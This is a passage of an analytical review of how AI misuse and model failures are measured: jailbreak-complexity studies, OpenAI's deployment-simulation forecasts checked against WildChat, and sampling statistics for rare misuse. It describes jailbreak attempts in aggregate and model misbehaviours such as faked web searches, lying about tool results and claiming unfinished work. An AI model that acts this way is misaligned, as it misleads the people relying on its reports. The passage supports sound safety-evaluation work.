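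Both studies therefore conclude that AI helps people more when they already have skills. Talos saw little protection from safeguards, while Hughes and colleagues found encouraging signs that safeguards limit new kinds of harm. Selection could explain much of this disagreement, because someone who gives up after a refusal may complain on a forum but leaves no long log of a working attack. The studies also appeared five months apart, in a year when the tools changed quickly.

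Talos writes that attackers' use of AI is "exploding", but its logs can't establish that because they include only people who were using AI. Measuring growth would also require knowing how many attackers weren't using it. The forum study provides better evidence on that, despite the boasting and secrecy on forums. Hughes and colleagues make a related complaint that security vendors have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon.

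### Are users bounded in what they create?

Concealment matters most when someone uses a log to infer what people cannot do. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analysed about 104,000 of the 2.2 million conversations gathered from six public datasets. The datasets included WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and two collections from contests at the hacker conference DEF CON in which people tried to break models.

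The researchers called a conversation a jailbreak attempt if the user's side scored above a toxicity threshold, and a successful attempt if the chatbot's side did too. They then compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations on 12 measures of complexity, such as length, variety of vocabulary and how much the text could be compressed.

To judge the size of a difference they used Cliff's delta. Pick one text at random from each group. Delta is the chance that the first text scores higher minus the chance that it scores lower:

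$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$$

The largest difference was in length, where successful jailbreaks had a delta of 0.20 against ordinary conversations, meaning the jailbreak was longer 60% of the time, ignoring ties. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the delta was below 0.15 in absolute value, which the researchers treat as negligible. They conclude that jailbreaks in practice have a complexity ceiling and that users are "stuck" beneath it, perhaps because of limits on human language and thought.

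The argument needs roughly these premises:

1. The conversations with high toxicity scores are jailbreak attempts.
2. Those conversations are about as complex as ordinary ones.
3. If people were creating much more complex jailbreaks, some would appear in these datasets.
4. If people do not create them, it is because they can't.

The measurements support the claim that jailbreak attempts and ordinary conversations are about equally complex. The labels are less reliable, because a user who swears at a chatbot counts as attempting a jailbreak, while a polite request for malware may count as ordinary conversation. Creo and colleagues say they chose this definition because nobody can reliably measure intent in such data. Others could relabel the same conversations and repeat the comparison.

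Relabelling the data cannot justify the assumption that complex jailbreaks would appear in the datasets if people were creating them. In all six datasets, people either chose to publish their conversations or typed them where somebody was collecting data. Someone with a valuable jailbreak has good reason to do neither, since the provider is more likely to block it once it is published. According to Dupont and colleagues, forum members withhold their best knowledge even from each other.

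Larger samples can reveal rare misuse, but finding misuse that people deliberately keep out of the data requires another method. Suppose one conversation in ten million contains a sophisticated jailbreak. A random sample of 2.2 million conversations would have about a 20% chance of including one, and a larger sample would raise that chance. But if the people who write these jailbreaks avoid public datasets altogether, no sample from those datasets will include one, however large it is.

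Creo and colleagues have a second argument for the ceiling. In some distributions, called power laws, extreme values are rare but much less so than one might expect, as with the wealth of the very rich. They tested for this pattern and never found it, and took its absence as a sign of natural limits. That doesn't follow. Under an exponential distribution, one of the alternatives they tested, the chance of exceeding a level $x$ is

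$$P(X > x) = e^{-\lambda x}$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The chance shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so extreme values become very rare without any ceiling. The measures also describe the wording of a message and not the scheme behind it. A good-morning message to a widow is simple text, however elaborate the fraud.

The researchers' case is stronger than these objections imply. Their data included DEF CON contestants, who had every reason to try hard but wrote nothing much more complex than anyone else. Talos's logs also support them, because Talos found no elaborate encoding or trickery even among people with real criminal aims. The researchers acknowledge that their data reflect only what users attempted during the study period and that more sophisticated jailbreaks could exist. But they are probably right that most attempts to misuse a public chatbot are simple.

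Talos, however, explains that the attackers had little need for complicated requests because simple ones mostly got them what they wanted. Low complexity may therefore reflect how little was needed to get results from the models, rather than the limit of what people could manage.

Seeing what users do when a model gets stricter could help tell these explanations apart. Creo and colleagues have some evidence from WildChat, where the chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and users' messages did not become more complex. That is consistent with their view that users had reached their limit, but also with users giving up or taking their requests to another model, as the Spanish-speaking attacker did. WildChat has no record of where users went next.

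## Whether public prompts predict failures in private traffic

Public datasets can't include people who avoid them, but they might still predict how a model will behave with everyone else. A company that holds private conversations can check whether they do. In 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well old ChatGPT conversations predict a new model's failures, then repeated the test with the public WildChat dataset in place of the private data.

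The public prompts predicted failures in private traffic better than one might expect from conversations two to three years old. But the researchers measured an average failure rate across many kinds of mistakes, so we can conclude much less about misuse from their results.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. For example, a ChatGPT user might have sent GPT-5.2 three messages about a dispute with a landlord. Software removes identifying details, picks one of the user's messages at random, and deletes everything after it. Before its release, GPT-5.4 writes a new reply to that message. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the reply for each kind of misbehaviour on a fixed list. The forecast is the share of replies that the grader marks as bad across hundreds of thousands of conversations. After the release, the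 same grader marks GPT-5.4's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study's 1.3 million conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer. Of the 20 categories on the list, eleven cover content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment, extremism and help with crime. The other nine mostly cover the model's own conduct, such as inventing facts or lying about what a tool returned.

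The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the real rates were available. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before its release, then improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so they could not have adjusted the new forecasts to fit them.

### An error measured as a ratio

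Most of these misbehaviours occur in fewer than one reply in a thousand, so the plain difference between forecast and reality would look tiny even when the forecast was badly wrong. The researchers use a ratio instead. If the forecast rate is $f$ and the real rate is $r$, the error is

$$\max\left(\frac{f}{r}, \frac{r}{f}\right)$$

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 for forecasts made from private conversations. The error is the factor by which a forecast is too high or too low, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. In the paper's example, the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, and forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5.

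Some errors were far larger. The forecast for calculator hacking, the fake web searches described earlier, was 1.7 per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would do it as often as GPT-5.2 had would have given a forecast of 11.0, too low by a factor of only about 3.2.

Most of the largest errors seem to come from the simulation, not from changes in what users typed. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own users. This should have removed the error if old prompts were the cause, but much of it remained. If the simulation had matched the real product exactly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the main cause was a difference in the software used to run the model, which they say they have since fixed.

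The simulation's forecast was closer than assuming no change from the previous model in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The score measures how surprising the real counts would have been if the forecast had been right, so it depends mostly on common misbehaviour. The two categories that affected it most were invented facts, where the simulation did much worse than assuming no change, and lying about tools, where it did much better.

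The simulation's prediction was closer to the real rate than the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. This pattern is desirable in a warning system, although a forecaster can't know beforehand which categories will change.

### Prompts chosen because they caused failures

OpenAI's usual test of disallowed content, Challenging Prompts, is drawn from real conversations in which earlier models answered badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these prompts are not representative of average traffic. GPT-5.4 failed on 21.0% of the harassment prompts in the set, more than 300 times the 0.063% rate at which it produced harassment in replies to real users.

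A set like this could still show whether a new model will be better or worse than the last. Williams and colleagues checked this for nine categories of disallowed content over three releases, 27 comparisons in all. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

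The 92% figure covers nine categories and pools three releases, but it is easy to misread. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives it straight after mentioning 20 categories, and an online summary by Williams and colleagues attributes it to their GPT-5.4 study. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation got all four large changes right, and Challenging Prompts got two right.

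Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts concern extremism. No model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 failed on any extremism prompt in the set, so the set predicted no change each time, which the researchers counted as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation is right nine times out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven, a much smaller advantage. But a test set has a serious weakness if it shows no change while the real rate goes from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6.

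The test set also underestimated GPT-5.4's failures on non-violent crime. GPT-5.2 failed on 7.7% of the set's prompts in this category, and GPT-5.4 failed on none. The researchers used the past relationship between test scores and real rates to forecast 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. GPT-5.4 no longer failed on the old hard cases, but it still helped with other requests that the set didn't contain.

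One clear advantage of real prompts over invented ones is that models seldom recognise them as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were evaluations, it classified as evaluations 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of items in each group of traditional tests. Those traditional tests were coding tasks, exam questions and staged scenarios. A set made up entirely of real but harmful prompts might be easier to recognise than ordinary traffic, and this comparison doesn't show whether it is.

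### The same test with WildChat

For the public version of the test, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. The estimated failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the test used recent private conversations. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of 2.44 times gives an estimate of about 4 or 24, and an error of 1.75 times gives about 6 or 18.

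That loss of accuracy is modest given how much WildChat differs from current use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, that about 67% of the conversations they sampled had two user messages or fewer and that 3% consisted of a single greeting. GPT-5.1 still engaged in calculator hacking about as often on these prompts as it did with real users, although the behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, long after the prompts were written.

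The post and the paper give somewhat different numbers because they cover different models and categories:

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested on WildChat | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Categories tracked | 20 | 19 |
| Biological risk | Not included | Included |
| Separate category for sexual content involving minors | Yes | No |
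| Average error for the model's own misconduct | 2.5 times | 3.6 times |
| The same, if the grader can't see the model's reasoning | 3.1 times | 4.0 times |

The last row matters to outside auditors, who usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Without it, their accuracy seems to fall only slightly on average, although Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

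They also report that 95% of the predictions for their five models were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. For a real rate of 10 per 100,000, the prediction could then be anywhere from about 0.9 to 110. This is accurate enough to separate very common failures from very rare ones, but an auditor judging whether a particular rate is alarming may need more precise predictions.

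Errors of this size also make it difficult to choose between two models. In 14 of the 20 categories, the real rate changed by a factor of less than 2.44 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so an average error could hide the change. Some of the error probably affects both models alike and cancels out, which would help explain why estimates from WildChat still identified the better model 63.9% of the time.

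WildChat was weakest on what Sheahan and Carroll call agentic categories, which cover failures involving tools and longer tasks, such as a model claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. They report that errors in these six categories were about 37 times as large as those in the rest. That is hard to reconcile with the table's average of 3.6 across eight categories, including all six agentic ones. No error can be smaller than 1, so an ordinary average would have to be at least 28. They may have averaged the two figures in different ways. WildChat plausibly does worse on agentic categories, because most of its conversations are short and involve no tools, but the 37 shouldn't be taken literally.

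### From accurate forecasts to representative prompts

Sheahan and Carroll conclude that public conversations are a useful tool for outside researchers, especially for failures in ordinary chat. Their evidence supports that. Somebody could easily take the result further and argue that public prompts are good enough for testing misuse too:

1. Models fail about as often on WildChat prompts as they do in private ChatGPT traffic.
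2. The private traffic that OpenAI measured includes misuse in roughly its true proportions.
3. The grader recognises harmful help when a model gives it.
4. Accuracy averaged over all categories also holds for the categories that involve misuse.
5. So safety test sets drawn from public prompts represent actual misuse well enough.

The WildChat test supports the claim about failure rates, at least for OpenAI's models and within a factor of two or three on average. There is much less evidence for the next three claims. Even if all four were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because it concerns safety test sets and Sheahan and Carroll didn't test one. They used a random sample of WildChat, which they contrast with the benchmarks that other teams have made by selecting its difficult prompts. A set of only the prompts that a classifier flags is a different collection, and nobody has checked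 such a set against private traffic. The results for Challenging Prompts suggest that selection can make prompts much worse at predicting failures, even when they come from the right users.

### Failure rates can change while misuse stays the same

The conclusion also needs a link between how often models fail and how often people misuse them. The study provides no such link, and its own figures show why one can't be assumed. These are the real rates per 100,000 replies while each model was in use:

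| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |

These rates more than tripled, halved and then doubled again within about seven months. Changes in the models are a much more likely cause than changes in how often ChatGPT's users sought hateful content. When GPT-5.4 answered old prompts from GPT-5.2's users, the rate of hateful replies was 25.1 per 100,000, compared with 17.8 for GPT-5.2 itself. Flaws in the simulation could explain part of that rise, but changes in user behavior cannot, because users wrote no new prompts for the simulation.

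A falling rate of harmful replies is just as ambiguous. Suppose 40 in every 100,000 requests are for help with fraud. A model that helps with half of them gives 20 harmful replies, and a stricter successor that helps with a quarter gives 10, even though attempted fraud hasn't changed. The rate would also fall from 20 to 10 if the model stayed the same and half the fraudsters stopped using it.

The study also leaves out refused attempts, because the grader marks only the model's last reply. The calculation that Yu and colleagues propose requires the failure rate and the prevalence separately, whereas deployment simulation measures the two multiplied together. This combined figure is arguably more useful to a company deciding whether to release a model, but it can't be separated afterwards. OpenAI could estimate attempts in a separate study by grading users' messages as well as the replies.

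### Traffic missing from both sides of the comparison

OpenAI's measured traffic may not contain misuse in its true proportions, because of the exclusions described earlier, such as Temporary Chats, business accounts, the API and users who opt out of training. Williams and colleagues also left out OpenAI's own staff and the coding agent Codex. There are good privacy reasons for most of these exclusions, and the researchers say their rates best describe the remaining traffic.

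The forecast and the rate used to check it both come from filtered traffic, so comparing them can't reveal errors caused by leaving out misuse in the excluded traffic. Suppose the included half of all traffic has 10 harmful replies per 100,000 and the excluded half has 50. The true overall rate is then 30 per 100,000. A forecast of 11 would be only 1.1 times the rate in the included half, but too low by a factor of 2.7 for all traffic.

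Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether excluded users misuse ChatGPT more than other users do. Most people who opt out of training presumably do so for privacy. But opting out takes little effort, and someone planning fraud has more reason than most to do it.

The paper does cover coding agents in a separate experiment, which replayed about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a later simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks is likewise more useful for judging risk inside the company than for directly measuring safety outside it. Studying employees makes sense if the concern is an agent deleting the wrong files, but they are a poor substitute for the attackers whose coding-assistant logs Cisco Talos recovered.

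### A grader that misses the same thing twice

Agreement between forecast and reality is also weaker evidence about the grader than it looks. Let $d$ be the share of harmful replies that the grader recognises, and suppose that it raises no false alarms. If $d$ is the same before and after release, the ratio of the two measured rates is

$$\frac{d \times f}{d \times r} = \frac{f}{r}$$

The grader's detection rate affects the forecast and the measured rate equally, so the two can match closely however many failures the grader misses. Suppose models write sales letters for a bond that doesn't exist in 100 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader recognises a tenth of them. The measured rate would be 10 per 100,000, and the forecast might be 11. The forecast would be off by a factor of only 1.1, but the true rate would be about ten times either number.

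GPT-5 Thinking is far better at interpreting text than the moderation tools that flagged none of the romance-baiting dialogues, so it may well catch frauds that they miss. Williams and colleagues also reused graders that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards. But even GPT-5 Thinking can't determine from the letter that the bond is fake.

Graders also make the opposite mistake and flag problems that aren't there. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.868 out of 1 on the hate prompts in the Challenging Prompts set, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. The company also suspects that removing personal details causes the grader to flag invented facts where there are none, and that this may affect the two models differently. A grading error that differs between models doesn't cancel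 out when they are compared, so it can look like a change in behaviour.

### Results for the categories closest to misuse

Averages over 20 categories include both help with violent crime and a chatbot falsely claiming to be working in the background. The six categories below are closer to misuse than the full set. The forecasts come from private conversations with GPT-5.2, and the rates are per 100,000 replies.

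| Category | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate | Error | Error if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 12.0 | 11.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

These results are better than the overall verdict. The simulation predicted better than assuming no change in every category except harassment, although some of the margins are small and this group of six was not preregistered. Replaying recent private conversations appears to work reasonably well for replies that the grader can recognise as harmful.

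Four of the six forecasts were too low, and the largest underestimate was for extremism. For harassment, OpenAI estimated before the release that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with its policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000. It expected a lower rate in real use, where other safeguards also apply. The researchers later measured a rate of 63.4 per 100,000, so their revised forecast of 36.5 was less accurate than the original estimate.

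The WildChat averages may not hold for these categories, because 100,000 conversations per model contain very few cases of a rare failure. Even if WildChat matched private traffic perfectly, a failure with a rate of 4.6 per 100,000, like extremism, would turn up about five times on average, and there would be a one in six chance of finding two cases or fewer. The prediction could then be wrong by a factor of two or more by chance alone.

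Only Sheahan and Carroll include biological risk, where the harm that worries people most may be much rarer still. If a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen once in every million conversations, a sample of 100,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such case. The auditor's estimate of zero would look reassuring but be almost uninformative. WildChat is also likely to be a poor predictor of misuse through coding agents, because it predicts poorly wherever use has moved on from short chats.

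### What an outside auditor gains

Outsiders normally have to take a company's word for how its models behave in private conversations. With WildChat and access to a model, they can now estimate many ordinary failure rates, and for OpenAI's models they have some idea of how wrong the estimates are likely to be. If a company claimed that its model almost never invents facts, but the model did so in 2% of replies to random WildChat prompts, outsiders could reasonably ask the company to explain the difference.

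The estimates are less certain for other companies' models, because OpenAI could check them only against its own traffic and because WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT. For a looser comparison, Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to classify replies as misaligned or not. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. These models' ranking on the WildChat prompts was almost identical to their Petri ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

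The agreement between the rankings could mean that ordinary prompts reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, that common faults such as invented facts and badly judged refusals drive both rankings. If newer models have fewer faults of every kind, almost any two tests would rank them in a similar order. Under either explanation, the agreement does not show that WildChat contains the requests a serious offender would make.

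Private data also has limits when failures are very rare. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. For these, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations where failures are most likely and correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

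## Estimating rare misuse from a provider's own traffic

A provider can estimate total misuse, including what its classifier missed, by reading a random sample of its traffic that includes unflagged conversations. When misuse is rare, these estimates can rule out high rates but measure low ones imprecisely, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the huge number of conversations that looked harmless.

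### Finding nothing in a random sample

Suppose staff read $n$ conversations picked at random and find no misuse. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding nothing is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Staff who find no misuse in 3,000 conversations can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

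Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations in a month, and 1,000 of them, or one in 10,000, are misuse. Staff who read 10,000 random conversations have a 37% chance of finding no cases, and their upper limit for the month would then be 3,000. If they find exactly one, their estimate of 1,000 happens to be right, but the 95% range around it runs from about 25 to about 5,600. To get within 20% of the true number, they would need to read about a million conversations and find roughly 100 cases.

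The rule of three also assumes that a reviewer will recognise misuse after seeing it once. Williams and colleagues were more cautious when they searched about 700,000 sampled items of ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of model misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, they could rule out only kinds more common than one in 35,000. The rule of three would have given about one in 230,000.

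### Reading more where misuse is likelier

Stratified sampling makes better use of the reviewers' time. The provider splits its traffic into groups, for instance by classifier score, samples each group at its own rate, and weights the results back to the whole:

$$\text{estimated cases} = \sum_h N_h \times \frac{x_h}{n_h}$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of conversations in group $h$, $n_h$ the number that staff read, and $x_h$ the number of cases they find.

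Suppose the classifier puts 800 of the month's 1,000 cases among its 50,000 top-scoring conversations, and staff read 5,000 conversations from each group:

| Group | Conversations | True cases | Cases staff find | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top scores | 50,000 | 800 | about 80 | 800 | about 635 to 965 |
| The rest | 9,950,000 | 200 | probably 0 | 0 | 0 to about 5,970 |

By the rule of three, the upper limit for the second group is 3/5,000 of 9.95 million, or 5,970. That group contains a fifth of the cases but accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty. The range for the top-scoring conversations is already narrow enough, so reading more of them would help little.

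In about one audit in ten, staff would find a case in the second group. Each conversation they read there represents 1,990 conversations, so the estimate would jump from 800 to 2,790. The estimates would average 1,000 over many audits, but hardly any audit would come close to that number. A provider that published the estimate monthly would report long flat stretches with an occasional alarming spike, even if users never changed their behaviour.

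Stratifying still reduces the standard error, from about 1,000 cases with 10,000 random reviews to about 640 with the split above. The best possible split reduces it to about 510, but it puts nearly 8,800 of the 10,000 reviews in the low-scoring group, where staff will most likely find nothing. An enforcement team judged on the accounts it bans would find it hard to justify spending so many reviews there.

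If the provider forgot the weights, its 80 cases in 10,000 reviews would suggest a rate of 0.8%, which is 80 times too high. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well models understand people from their long chat histories, avoids a similar mistake. It has 1,227 messages drawn without regard to whether a good reply needs memory of earlier chats, and 373 picked because it does. It uses only the first group to calculate rates that describe the traffic, since a pooled figure would describe neither group.

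### A real audit of rejected conversations

The maintainers of *sharetrawl*, the collection of publicly shared chats, published an audit of this kind in September 2026. A cheap language model first scores every conversation for harm and rejects those below 5. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, then scores the rest and flags those at 50 or above. To check what the cheap model missed, the maintainers ran Opus on 2,000 of the rejected conversations, and it flagged one.

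One miss in 2,000 is a rate of 0.05%, with a 95% interval from 0.01% to 0.28%. Across the 151,783 rejected conversations, that comes to about 76 missed flags, or 429 at the interval's upper bound. Including them would raise the collection's flagged rate from 6.15% to about 6.18%, or to 6.32% at the upper bound.

The result is so reassuring partly because the cheap model rejected only 62% of the conversations and flags are common in this collection. In the chatbot example, one miss in 2,000 low-scoring conversations would imply almost 5,000 missed cases, and the upper end of the same interval would imply about 28,000. An error rate that hardly matters for *sharetrawl* would make an estimate unreliable for something that happens once in 10,000 conversations.

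The audit measures how often the cheap model rejects a conversation that Opus would flag. Both models classify conversations from their text, and no human labelled any of them. Fraud that both models classify as harmless, like the bond letter, therefore does not count as a miss.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Language models have made it cheap to analyse conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations with Claude at $48.81. At that price, a provider could analyse all 10 million conversations for about $4,900, which would eliminate sampling error but not the model's mistakes.

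Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests and use a standard correction. Let $t$ be the share of true cases that the classifier flags and $f$ the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. If the true rate is $\pi$, the share of all conversations flagged is

$$q = t\pi + f(1 - \pi)$$

and solving for the true rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

Suppose the classifier catches 80% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. Over the month it flags 800 real cases and about 10,000 harmless ones, so $q$ is about 0.108%. From this, the formula recovers the true rate of 0.01%, or 1,000 cases.

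That works only if the provider knows the false-positive rate $f$ almost exactly. If it believes $f$ is 0.09%, the formula gives about 2,250 cases, but if it believes $f$ is 0.11%, the formula gives about minus 250. To measure a rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check about 380,000 harmless conversations by hand. The correction is therefore nearly useless for rare behaviour, though very useful for common behaviour, unless staff check each flagged conversation and remove the false positives.

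Confirming flags doesn't account for misuse that the classifier missed. To correct for that, the provider needs $t$, the share of misuse that the classifier catches. If it measures $t$ on cases it already knows about, the value will be too high, because a classifier caught most of those cases. The corrected estimate of misuse will then be too low.

Both error rates also vary with the kind of conversation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore estimates a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates separately within each stratum, and credits this with part of its gain in accuracy. It tests the method on datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies, where harmful items are common. Errors small enough to tolerate in those datasets could still exceed a misuse rate of one in 10,000.

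### Rates that companies have published

Social media companies have published prevalence estimates for years. Meta samples views of content on Facebook, has reviewers label the content, and reports the share of views that were of content that broke its rules. Its first figure for hate speech, for the third quarter of 2020, was 10 to 11 views per 10,000. YouTube's equivalent measure, the violative view rate, was 16 to 18 per 10,000 in the following quarter. For rarer material such as terrorist propaganda, Meta has often given only an upper limit, because its samples contained too few cases for a precise estimate.

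Views are a sensible unit for a social network, where a post that a million people see can do more harm than one that nobody sees. They are much less useful for a chatbot, because when a scammer uses one to write a letter, the scammer is usually the only person who views the conversation, and the victim sees only the letter.

The closest AI precedent concerns mental health rather than misuse, but the measurement problem is similar. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.15% showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. OpenAI warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that at such low rates, small differences in measurement can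 change the numbers significantly. By the correction formula, if OpenAI's method wrongly flagged just 0.05% of users, a third of the 1.2 million would be false alarms.

### Conversations, accounts and networks

Such a rate can be per user or per conversation, and the two are easy to confuse. heise's *ChatGPT* describes the 0.15% as a share of conversations, but multiplies it by the number of users to get 1.2 million conversations. It also gives a rate of 0.05% of chats. A per-user rate and a per-chat rate can differ threefold and both be correct, because most people who have one troubling conversation in a week also have several ordinary ones.

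The share of accounts that misuse a chatbot could be higher or lower than the share of conversations that involve misuse. Suppose the month's 10 million conversations come from 2 million accounts and include 1,000 cases of misuse. If 1,000 accounts have one case each, 0.05% of accounts misused the chatbot. If 20 accounts have 50 cases each, 0.001% did. The rate per conversation is 0.01% in both situations, but a provider would respond to them very differently.

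To estimate the rate per account, the provider should sample accounts and read each one's history for the month. This takes more work per account and is no better at finding 20 accounts among 2 million, since a sample of 10,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including one. But reading the whole history makes misuse easier to recognize. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations", as they are in the romance scams described earlier.

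Some misuse is visible only when accounts are compared. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that somebody was coordinating them, and banned them. Reviewers reading a random sample would have missed this, however careful they were, because each conversation was harmless on its own.

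### Clio and the limits of clusters

Anthropic found that network with Clio, a system that lets staff study traffic without reading it. Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries into clusters, and Claude writes a title and description for each. For research, Clio drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes descriptions that still contain private information. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category.

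Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers. Claude rated a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play, but they wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters. As with the *sharetrawl* audit, one model served as the standard for another, so misuse that both missed would not show up as a disagreement.

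Clio is poorly suited to measuring rare misuse. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it finds patterns across many conversations and is not useful for a single case of extreme misuse. It could also miss rare misuse that recurs. A sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 25 cases of something that happens once in 10,000. If Clio dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, the researcher might never see those 25 cases, even if they were nearly identical.

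Anthropic turns those minimums off for its own safety investigations and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Outsiders get results with the minimums still in place. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations but saw only the clusters and tallies.

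According to Anthropic's guidance for these teams, *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the clusters "cannot be used to make strong claims about the prevalence of different harms". The instructions to Claude favour descriptions that name harmful behaviour, so a cluster's title can sound worse than most of the conversations in it. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. If a question asks Claude to identify a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one. To measure prevalence, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories with a classifier, then using clusters to see what each category contains.

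Anthropic also removed or redacted some clusters before sharing the results, including those that described how users got around its safeguards. These accounted for between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study. The omission is small for research on how people collaborate with Claude, but for misuse that occurs in 0.01% of conversations, the missing part is at least 300 times as large as the misuse a researcher would want to measure.

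### From a small test to millions of attempts

A prevalence estimate measures how often people attempt misuse. Cases where the model then helps them can also be too rare to measure directly, but researchers have more options for estimating their frequency because they can run a model on the same prompt as many times as they like.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, begin with the chance that a given prompt produces a harmful answer. A prompt that fails a hundred times may still succeed once in 100,000. Across many prompts, most of the danger lies in the few with the highest chances. The researchers found that these highest chances grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. If $Q(n)$ is the chance for the most dangerous one in $n$ prompts, then approximately

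$$-\log Q(n) = C \, n^{-\beta}$$

with $C$ and $\beta$ fitted to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test.

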